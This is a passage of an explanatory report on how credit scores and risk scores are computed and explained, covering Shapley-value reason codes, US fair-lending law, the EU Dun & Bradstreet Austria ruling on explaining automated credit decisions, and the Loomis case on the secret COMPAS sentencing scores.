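A lender begins with the application and a credit report, the record of a person's debts and payments that a credit bureau keeps. A model uses these to estimate the probability of default, meaning the chance that the borrower will stop paying. The lender multiplies this by the share of the loan it would lose in a default, which gives the expected loss. It then adds its funding cost, which tends to follow the policy rate, and a margin for running costs and profit:

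interest rate ≈ funding cost + margin + (probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default).

Suppose funding costs 4 per cent, the margin is 3 per cent and the lender loses 60 per cent of the loan when a borrower defaults. An applicant with a 10 per cent probability of default would pay 4 + 3 + 6, or 13 per cent. At a probability of 18 per cent she would pay 17.8 per cent. (A real lender would charge both somewhat more, because people who default also stop paying interest.)

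The model estimates only the probability of default. The lender sets the margin and may charge more to customers who are unlikely to compare offers, so an accurate estimate of risk does not guarantee a fair price.

### What changes when machine learning replaces a scorecard

A traditional scorecard adds or subtracts points for each item in an application. A borrower might lose 40 points for using more than 80 per cent of her card limits and 30 for a credit history shorter than two years. Statisticians usually derive the points from logistic regression, which gives each item a fixed weight and converts the total into a probability. A clerk can add up the points and see which items lowered the borrower's score most.

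Machine-learned models can weigh the same item differently depending on the rest of a borrower's record. High card use might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone who has repaid loans for 20 years. XGBoost, a common type of model, builds decision trees like those in the ECB's forest, but in sequence, so that each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Machine-learned models can also use many more items. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) picked 35 by hand for their logistic regression but gave their machine-learned models 219, including missed payments, changes in debt and court judgments.

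More accurate predictions raise the estimated risk of some borrowers and lower that of others. "Predictably Unequal?" by Fuster and co-authors, first circulated in 2018, examined how these gains and losses fall across racial groups in the American mortgage market. It compared a random forest with a less accurate logistic regression, according to *Credit Scores* (2024), and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the switch to the random forest. In the paper's simulated market, interest rates also moved further apart, both between racial groups and within them. The paper attributed this mainly to the forest's greater flexibility in fitting default risk, and less to its ability to infer a borrower's race from other data. Because the rates were simulated, they indicate what lenders might charge using such a model, not what any lender charged.

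Removing race from the data does not ensure that a model ignores it. Blattner and Nelson found that machine-learned models were better than logistic regression at predicting which people belonged to a minority or had low incomes. A model trained to predict default could make use of race in this way, though the finding does not prove that it does.

Researchers also disagree about how much disadvantaged borrowers can gain from better models. The model in *Credit Scores* ranked people by default risk more accurately than a conventional credit score, especially among people with low scores. Blattner and Nelson argue that more sophisticated models do little for marginalised borrowers because the main problem is the data about them. Both could be right, since a new model can improve on the old score for most people with low scores and still be least accurate for those whose credit records contain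 the least information.

### Rate gaps in American mortgages

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence on the rates that lenders actually charge. Discrimination in rates is hard to show because a lender may legally charge a riskier borrower more, and researchers seldom know everything the lender knew about the risk. The study avoids this problem by using mortgages guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that bear the cost if the borrower defaults. The companies charge lenders for the guarantee according to the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. Two borrowers who match on both should therefore cost the lender the same, so default risk cannot justify a difference in their rates.

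Black and Latino borrowers nevertheless paid more, particularly in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. The 2019 working paper by Bartlett and colleagues put the gap for first-purchase mortgages at 7.9 basis points (0.079 percentage points), or about $200 in the first year on a $250,000 mortgage. The 2022 version, which also covers loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), estimates that the gap costs minority borrowers over $450 million a year in total.

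Algorithms reduced some of these gaps. The gaps at online "fintech" lenders were smaller than those at other lenders on FHA-insured mortgages issued from 2009 to 2015, but similar on loans guaranteed by the two companies. The working paper also estimated that discrimination led lenders to reject between 740,000 and 1.3 million minority applications over the same years, but found no discrimination in fintech lenders' approvals. The estimate for rejections is less secure than the one for rates, because even with a guarantee, lenders can have legitimate reasons to reject an application.

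Bartlett and colleagues measured these gaps through what amounts to an outcome audit, without inspecting any lender's software. No single borrower could have done this, because a difference of $200 a year shows up only in a comparison of many similar loans.

### The Apple Card investigation

In a 2019 dispute over the Apple Card, customers compared only two cases, their own credit limit and their spouse's. Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched the credit card that August, and Goldman decided who got one and on what terms. In November an entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own most property jointly. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* gives the entrepreneur's name as Hansson and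 reports that Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his own limit was ten times his wife's. Wozniak added: "Hard to get to a human for a correction though."

The couples' suspicion was reasonable, given what they knew. Each couple believed that husband and wife had the same finances, so the only obvious difference between the spouses was their sex. Nobody had given them another explanation, and Goldman made new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher limit.

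The state's financial regulator had far more evidence. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and used regression analysis to compare women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. It found no evidence that the bank had discriminated unlawfully, either on purpose or through a neutral policy with unequal effects. It also had the bank explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department, and each time the bank could name factors such as income, debts, credit score or missed payments. Spouses who shared bank accounts typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had only one.

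The bank could therefore retrieve the reasons for its decisions but had not given them to its customers. The department noted that the law required the bank to explain only refusals, but criticised its lack of transparency, which had made the confusion worse.

The department's finding on discrimination rests on a comparison of people with equivalent credit records, which cannot show whether the records themselves are fair. If a couple put the mortgage in the husband's name only, the wife builds a thinner record, and her lower credit limit then appears justified in the regression. The department called unequal access to credit a systemic problem and wanted the laws on credit scoring strengthened.

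Goldman raised both women's limits within days of the complaints and dropped the six-month wait. In June 2020 Goldman and Apple introduced a programme that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps, such as reducing card debt, that will lead to approval. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

### What American lenders must explain

Two federal statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require lenders to give reasons for an "adverse action", such as refusing an application or reducing a credit line. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by the non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, explains that lenders must state their principal reasons but need not describe their decision rules or say whether the applicant was too high or too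 low on some measure. The regulations discourage giving more than four reasons. One of their sample reasons, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", is fairly informative, but another, "Length of residence", leaves the applicant to guess what was wrong. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* adds that the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

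Lenders' duty to give reasons is weakest for the price of a loan. If someone applies for a loan at 9 per cent and accepts the lender's counteroffer of 14 per cent, ECOA does not treat the decision as adverse, and the lender does not have to give her its principal reasons. Since 2011, lenders have had to send a risk-based pricing notice to some borrowers whose terms are "materially less favorable" than those that a substantial proportion of other customers get. The notice states that the borrower's credit report affected the terms, and usually gives her credit score and the main factors behind it. It does not show how much each factor added to her interest rate. European law can require more, as the ruling on the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria shows.

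### How Shapley values divide a prediction

With a scorecard, the lender can find its principal reasons by looking up where the applicant lost the most points. A machine-learned model has no such points to look up, so lenders need another way to divide a prediction among the applicant's characteristics. The most common is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of joint work among the participants.

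In an invented example, a model predicts a 10 per cent risk of default for an ordinary applicant. For an otherwise identical applicant, it predicts 13 per cent if they have high card use, 12 per cent if they have a short credit history, and 18 per cent if they have both. Separately, the two factors add 3 and 2 percentage points, but together they add 8. To divide the 8 points between them, an analyst adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increase from each.

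| Order | Added by card use | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 13 − 10 = 3 | 18 − 13 = 5 |
| Short history first | 18 − 12 = 6 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Card use accounts for 4.5 points and history for 3.5, which add up to exactly 8. Under the earlier pricing assumptions, in which the lender loses 60 per cent of a loan in a default, card use adds 2.7 percentage points to the interest rate and history adds 2.1. A lender could print these figures on a loan offer, although American law does not require it.

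Each added factor doubles the number of model runs needed for the full calculation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts an applicant's data into six blocks, which already requires 64 runs for each comparison. The full calculation is impossible for 219 separate items, so programs such as SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimate the values, often from a random sample.

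The result also depends on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the lender replaces the ordinary applicant with one who also has a short history but low card use, the starting risk is 12 per cent, and card use accounts for the whole gap of 6 points. Her short history is no longer one of the reasons, although neither she nor the model has changed. American regulations allow lenders to compare a rejected applicant either with the average applicant or with people who only just passed, so two lenders could give her different reasons and both comply.

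Grouping data creates a further problem because, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out, a high value for a block of card data does not show whether the trouble is high use, a high balance or a low limit. The difference matters to the borrower because she can pay down a balance, but only the bank can raise her limit.

### How well the explanations hold up

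Blattner and colleagues tested such explanations on 3,000 people whose predicted risk of default was above 10 per cent, which they treated as the cut-off for a credit card. They asked companies that sell explanation software to name the four factors that had counted most against each person, and also ran several free programs themselves. Some of the tools used SHAP. Others used LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions for slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and derives the reasons from that formula.

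One test looked for other applicants who closely resembled the rejected person on the four factors named as reasons for the rejection. If those factors explained the decision, the model should reject the similar applicants too. Complex models accepted only 4 per cent of them when the best group of SHAP tools had named the factors. With LIME they accepted 28 per cent, hardly better than the 33 per cent for four factors picked at random. SHAP tools did worse when they ranked factors only by the size of their effect, regardless of whether it helped or hurt the applicant. Such a ranking can list a factor that helped the applicant as a reason for rejection.

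The tools often gave different reasons for the same rejection. When two of the better SHAP tools explained why a complex model rejected a person, they shared on average 1.8 of their four factors, compared with 2.4 for logistic regression. Some of these differences are minor. For example, one tool may list payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. When Blattner and colleagues grouped similar factors together, agreement on the complex models rose to about 2.3. LIME tools agreed on only 0.3 factors before grouping.

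The same tool may give different reasons for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reran one SHAP procedure on a model that confidently predicted a bad outcome for a loan applicant, and the leading reasons changed substantially between runs. Measures based on the average size of the values can hide this, because small changes in size are enough to reorder a list. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared rankings across different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest factors ranked fairly consistently, while the ranking of those in the middle varied. A notice with four reasons may easily include one of these middle factors.

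A borrower may care less about why she was refused than about what she could change. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome, such as "you would have been approved if you had used less than half of your card limit". Shapley values don't measure the effect of such a change. In the invented example, card use has a Shapley value of 4.5 points of risk, but an applicant who brought it down to normal would cut her risk by 6 points, from 18 to 12 per cent.

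Blattner and colleagues also asked the companies for a set of changes that would get each rejected person accepted within a year. The table shows the averages across tools.

| Type of model | Changes proposed per person | Share then accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

A list of 62 changes is too long for anyone to act on. A few tools found short lists, but often only by proposing unrealistic changes. With one tool, everyone could pass the logistic regression model by making four changes each, but about half of these changes were larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year. The proposals also treat each factor as if it could change without affecting the others. For example, someone who pays off her credit cards with a personal loan follows the advice on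 card debt but makes another part of her record worse.

Many of the 3,000 people were so far above the cut-off that no small change would have got them approved. Borrowers who want a lower rate may need a smaller change, since a modest fall in predicted risk can put them in a cheaper band. Nobody knew the true reasons for each rejection, so the tests can show that a tool beats random guessing but not that its four factors were the right ones.

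Later work suggests that no single test could settle this. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the factors named in the explanation and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Another deletes those factors and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose two entries in a credit report record the same missed payment, and either would be enough for a refusal. An explanation that names one of them passes the first test and fails the second, because the other entry is still there. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a notice can justify some choices of test, but they found that a procedure proposed by an American bank left other choices unjustified.

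### Federal retreat and state enforcement

For a time, federal guidance addressed this problem directly. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, issued a circular on complex algorithms. It said lenders could not excuse a failure to give reasons on the ground that their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB also reminded lenders to check the accuracy of any method they used to approximate the reasons for a model's decisions. In 2023 it issued a second circular, on the use of the sample forms.

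The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) reports that the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, including these two, and advises lawyers on how they can still use the old interpretations in court. The duty to give reasons comes from the statutes and remains in force, but the withdrawal removed the federal regulator's statement of how that duty applies to models that nobody can follow.

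Outcome audits can reveal disparate impact, the legal term for the unequal effects of a neutral policy. In a post carried by LexBlog, a law firm interpreted an earlier CFPB report to mean that the agency expected lenders to test every underwriting model for disparate impact and search for less discriminatory alternatives.

The CFPB has since reversed its position and now holds that ECOA does not cover disparate impact. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that the bureau had never taken this view in the law's nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* considers it unclear whether courts will agree.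 Burlingham's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* reports that federal banking agencies have also made their guidance on how banks should check their models more flexible.

The loss matters because audits can lead to remedies that explanations do not. When Blattner and colleagues removed the few factors that companies had identified as the main sources of racial disparities, the models became less accurate and hardly any fairer. Automated searches for both accuracy and fairness produced much better alternatives, without anyone having to identify the factors responsible.

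States can still enforce their own laws. Colorado has cut back its law on automated decisions, but Massachusetts has used existing consumer protection and fair lending law against a lender. On 10 July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. She alleged that Earnest had failed to limit the risk that its AI models would harm non-white and non-citizen customers (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that Earnest used the models to set loan terms and prices as well as to decide eligibility.

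The state's allegations covered simple rules as well as machine learning. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process with "knockout rules", which reject an applicant automatically. Earnest also used the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans, according to Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*. This rate can count against an applicant because of what other people did. Without the lender's records, she cannot tell whether her college affected her interest rate or whether the rule falls more heavily on Black and Hispanic applicants.

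Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the models had discriminated. Earnest agreed to set up a detailed system for governing its models, take steps against unfair lending and report regularly on its compliance (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC*, 2025).

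## The Dun &amp; Bradstreet Austria ruling on explaining a credit score

An American lender that refuses an applicant must give its principal reasons but need not explain how its model weighed them. In the European Union, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for more. Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, cover such decisions. Under Article 22, a company may not subject a person to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. If the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can still demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

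Article 15 lets people find out what data a company processes about them. For automated decisions, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much information that meant, until a ruling in a dispute over a phone contract in Vienna partly settled the question.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified in court papers as CK. The operator said she was not creditworthy enough, relying on an automated assessment by the company that is now Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Richard de la Tour (2024), the case's Advocate General, recounts what followed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Advocate General is a member of the EU's Court of Justice who proposes an answer before the judges rule.

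CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which told Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged that decision in court and largely lost. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the company had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly justified withholding it. The company's explanation was too vague for anyone to dispute. According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law, it had told her a score and said that it gave equal weight to certain sociodemographic data.

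The judgment was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, refused to do so on the ground that the company had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court had to work out exactly what an enforceable order should require the company to disclose.

The court noticed that the little CK had been told didn't fit what had happened to her. The company had told her that her credit rating was particularly high, yet according to the court, the profile it had actually generated treated her as unable to afford even €10 a month. The operator had apparently acted on a different assessment from the one she was given, and nobody seems to have explained in public why the company told CK one thing and the operator another. She could spot the problem only because the mismatch was so obvious. If the company had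 disclosed a mediocre rating, it would have seemed to explain the refusal, and she would have had no reason to doubt it.

A court-appointed expert concluded that CK could understand her profile only if she had the formula and knew how the company turned her data into the formula's inputs. To check that the company was telling the truth, the expert also wanted at least 25 comparable profiles from around the same time. If the disclosed rule was the real one, it should reproduce those people's scores too. But the profiles would not have been anonymous, so CK would have learned about the finances of at least 25 other people.

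Dun & Bradstreet objected that its algorithm was a trade secret. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Austria's Supreme Court had accepted that profiling algorithms qualify, and an Austrian statute generally ruled out access where it would reveal a business secret. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what to do.

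### Why a credit bureau has to answer for a lender's refusal

The phone operator had turned CK down, and Dun & Bradstreet had only supplied an assessment. A credit bureau can therefore argue that it decides nothing, while the lender can truthfully say that it doesn't know how the bureau arrived at the score. The right to an explanation depends on there being an automated decision, so if the bureau is right, the applicant could demand the logic only from the lender, which doesn't have it.

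The Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023, while CK's case was pending, in a judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman credit because of her SCHUFA score. When she asked the bureau for her data, it told her the score but only the broad outline of its method, according to SCL's *Advocate General says that the automated establishment of a probability* (2023). The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, so the duty to explain falls on the bureau, which has the model.

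A website that rejects every applicant beyond a cut-off clearly draws strongly on the score. It is less clear whether a bank employee who also looks at payslips and talks to the applicant does so. Much of the later litigation is about whether a decision draws strongly on the score.

### What the Court decided in February 2025

After the SCHUFA judgment, the Court asked the Vienna court whether it still needed an answer. The Vienna court did, because it still didn't know how detailed an explanation had to be or what to do about trade secrets. The Court ruled in CK's case (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how.

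The Court suggested that, to explain a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not follow either. The company can't refuse on the grounds that its process is too complex to explain.

CK therefore won the case but did not get the formula. Richard de la Tour had argued that algorithms are too technical to mean much to someone without training, and that plain explanations would serve CK better. That is true if CK reads the formula alone, but the argument is weaker once a lawyer or an expert helps her. The expert in Vienna had asked for the formula to check the plain explanation against it.

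Under the ruling, a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the 25 profiles. A member state can't fix the outcome of this weighing in advance, so the Austrian statute could not apply.

The Vienna court had already recognized that if only the judge sees the formula, CK cannot check for herself whether the explanation is true. Richard de la Tour thought that the person must be able to verify that the stated method leads to the result. Where the authority or court keeps the method secret, its own staff or an expert it appoints must do this check instead. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the judgment, calls the judgment a first step, since consumers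 still have no direct claim to the weights.

### What one applicant might learn

*TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), an order of Austria's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) in a separate case, records that a credit agency named payment problems, debt collection, insolvency, age and occupational training among the factors it considers. The agency said it assumed a higher risk for young people and that the details of the weighting were secret.

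A bureau that used similar factors might comply with the ruling by writing something like this to a rejected applicant (the figures are invented):

> Your score was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (lowest risk) to 5. The phone company rejects applicants above 3.5. We used only your age (23), your occupation (shop assistant) and one debt collection case (€140, opened in May and paid in September). Without the collection case, your score would have been 2.8. If you had been 40 and everything else had been the same, it would have been 3.6. Your occupation made no difference.

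The applicant might see that the €140 debt belongs to someone else with the same name, and have it removed. If the debt is hers, she knows that it caused the refusal, because her score would otherwise have been well under the limit. She also learns that her youth raised her score by 0.3 points, and can argue that her age should not count. She would have learned none of this from the agency's general remark that young people are riskier. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association two weeks after the judgment that a generic description would probably not suffice. The answer has to address the individual's case, and the authority can fine companies that do not comply.

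Counterfactual explanations like these are also easier to get right than a ranking of reasons, because the bureau only has to rerun the model with one entry changed. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on the ruling, considers such explanations a good method. But the bureau chooses which changes to report. It could mention the debt and omit a postcode that mattered just as much, so the applicant also needs the complete list of data.

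### The companies' case for secrecy

The companies have a better case for secrecy than Dun & Bradstreet's conduct might suggest. A good scoring formula takes years of data and work, and a competitor who obtained it could copy it for nothing. Even plain-language replies to customers can reveal a formula. If a score is a weighted sum of ten items plus a constant, 11 customers with sufficiently different data could pool their exact scores and solve for all 11 unknown numbers. A machine-learned model with hundreds of decision trees would take far more replies to imitate.

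Companies also worry that applicants will game the score. If people learn that several recent credit applications count against them, they can space their applications out without becoming more likely to repay. The score then predicts repayment less accurately, and the lender may charge everyone a little more to compensate. This is a reason to withhold some details, but only about things that people can easily change without changing their actual risk. It doesn't apply to overdue bills, because paying one makes the applicant a better customer, or to age, which applicants can't change.

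Case-by-case weighing suits these arguments, because a court can let an agency withhold the exact weight of recent applications and still make it disclose the debt collection entry. But this works only if the agency cooperates. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that in the separate Austrian case, the agency claimed trade secrecy without ever specifying what was secret, and did not hand over the material despite the court's repeated requests. On 28 May 2025 the court found that the agency had broken the GDPR and gave it four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

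The complainant in that case had waited since December 2018. The agency had earlier claimed to have no specific scores, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02 for him, which indicated very good creditworthiness. He learned that he had no bad score to correct only because the case went to court.

### What the right has been worth so far

Few people would put as much effort into a dispute over a €10 phone contract as CK did. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after she won her order, and her case then had to go back to Vienna. There appears to be no public record of what she finally received.

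Other courts have since disagreed about how much a person has to show before she is entitled to an explanation. LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, took a generous view in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). If a lender pays for a bureau's scores, the court presumes that the lender relies heavily on them unless the bureau proves otherwise. The presumption makes sense, since firms seldom pay for information they ignore.

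Two higher courts in Bavaria were stricter that summer. OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) held that an abstract possibility that a score influenced someone is not enough. In OLG München's *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the court would not order a bureau to stop scoring a man unless he could point to a decision that rested mainly on his score.

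Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took the strict view in June 2026. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. The company used such scores to decide whether customers could pay by invoice or in instalments, and its system could refuse these options automatically. The man asked the credit agency for an explanation in 2021, and a lower court ruled in his favour in November 2025. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had actually used the score to make a decision about him.

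This makes some sense, because a person can't contest a decision that nobody has made. But it reopens part of the gap that the SCHUFA judgment closed. The mail-order company knows what it did with the score, but the customer may have noticed only that he couldn't pay by invoice. CK didn't have this problem, because the phone company had told her that it refused her because of her credit standing.

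The condition also matters for loan prices. The right to an explanation isn't limited to refusals, so a borrower who gets a loan at 14 per cent instead of 9 could in principle ask the bureau why. She would have to show that the lender set the rate largely by her score and that the difference affects her significantly. None of these cases was about an interest rate, so it is hard to know how a court would rule.

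Companies have not won every later dispute. In *RS Vwgh 2025/12/17 Ro 2023/04/0029* (2025), the Supreme Administrative Court refused to drop a case just because the company had added to its explanation late. The data protection authority still considered the answer incomplete, and the court would have to examine whether it was.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many people ask for the logic behind a credit score, or how many get a useful answer. Some people request their personal data mainly to get money. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of abusive request for access* describes a man known for signing up to company newsletters, requesting his data and then claiming compensation. In March 2026 the Court of Justice held that a company may refuse even a first request if its sole purpose is to obtain compensation. The ruling shouldn't affect someone like CK,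 who wanted to know why she couldn't have a phone contract, but companies may try to apply it more widely.

The rulings may do more for people who never request an explanation, if credit bureaus change how they score everyone. SCHUFA has begun a transparency initiative, and *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek, 2025) lists the Court of Justice's rulings, political demands and a planned German law on scoring among the reasons.

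### The AI Act and the reform of the GDPR

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and significantly affect a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask whoever used the system what part it played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

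Article 86 differs from the GDPR in two ways that would help borrowers. The request goes to the lender, so the applicant doesn't have to find out which bureau supplied the score. It also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result. However, Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A traditional scorecard may also fall outside it if it is too simple to count as AI.

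Borrowers will have to wait for much of this protection. The "Omnibus", a law that amends the AI Act, came into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that it delays the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some, to August 2028. Credit scoring has the earlier date. These duties include keeping logs and technical documentation, which a court would need in order to check an explanation. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is unclear how useful it will be before the high-risk rules apply.

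The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, one of which would make it easier for companies to justify automated decisions as necessary for a contract, even where a person could have made the decision instead. In December 2025 the Datenschutzbehörde, in its *DSB Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), expected the European Parliament and the member states' governments to negotiate for at least two to three years, because the proposal goes well beyond technical adjustments. There is no sign that they have adopted it, so Articles 15 and 22 still apply in the form that the Court interpreted. More case law is likely before the reform is settled. Kellner and Legath (2025), in *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)*, report that a court has sent the Court of Justice further questions about automated credit scoring.

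## The Loomis case and secret risk scores in sentencing

In 2013, a Wisconsin judge cited a risk score when sending Eric Loomis to prison. A risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss court. Loomis could see his score, but the company that sells the software treats its method as a trade secret. He could not get the kind of explanation that a credit bureau in the European Union has to give when its score leads a company to refuse someone a phone contract. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, lists nine states, including Wisconsin, where judges received risk scores at sentencing.

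### What COMPAS takes in and reports

The software is called COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, designed it to help prison and probation departments decide where to place people, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. Staff take the information it uses from a person's criminal file and an interview or questionnaire. *Algorithmic Injustice* (Freeman, 2016) describes a survey of 137 questions. Some ask for facts about arrests, schooling, housing or relatives' crimes, and others ask how strongly the person agrees with a statement, such as one about whether an act is wrong.

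Most of the answers apparently do not affect the risk scores. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 items concern a person's needs, which COMPAS assesses separately so that staff can choose suitable programmes. Northpointe's user guide says that the risk scores depend largely on criminal history and slightly on things that can change, such as drug use and criminal associates.

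Loomis's report showed three scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Each score ranks a person's result against those of a "norm group" and is not a probability. Northpointe assembled this group from more than 30,000 assessments made across the United States in 2004 and 2005. A score of 8 means that the person's result was higher than those of about 70 per cent of the group. Freeman notes that a norm group made up mostly of low-risk people would push scores up, so someone who is not very dangerous could get an 8.

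Northpointe discloses the questions and describes the norm groups, but it keeps secret how much each answer counts and how the software combines the answers into a score.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In February 2013 someone fired a gun from a car in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Loomis had been driving. He denied it, saying he had driven the car only later that evening. He pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing a traffic officer and using a car without the owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges on the understanding that the judge could still consider them.

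A corrections official then wrote a report on Loomis for the judge and attached the COMPAS assessment, in which Loomis scored high on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. At the hearing on 12 August 2013, the prosecutor nevertheless offered them as a reason for the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment, as an individual who is at high risk". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision, according to *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* by Loomis's lawyer, Rosenberg (2015).

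Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. He added that the judge did not know how the software compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people came from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne refused and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

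### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed

Loomis appealed, arguing that the score had violated his right to due process in three ways. Because the method was secret, he could not check whether the judge had sentenced him on accurate information. The score described a group of people with similar histories, although he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case. It also took his sex into account.

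In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge. He had also received a list of 21 questions with the answers recorded for him, such as 12 earlier arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes. On individual sentencing, the court held that a judge may consider group data along with other factors. On sex, it held that using it made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

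The court did set limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must warn the judge in writing that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs factors and calculates scores;
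- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high risk;
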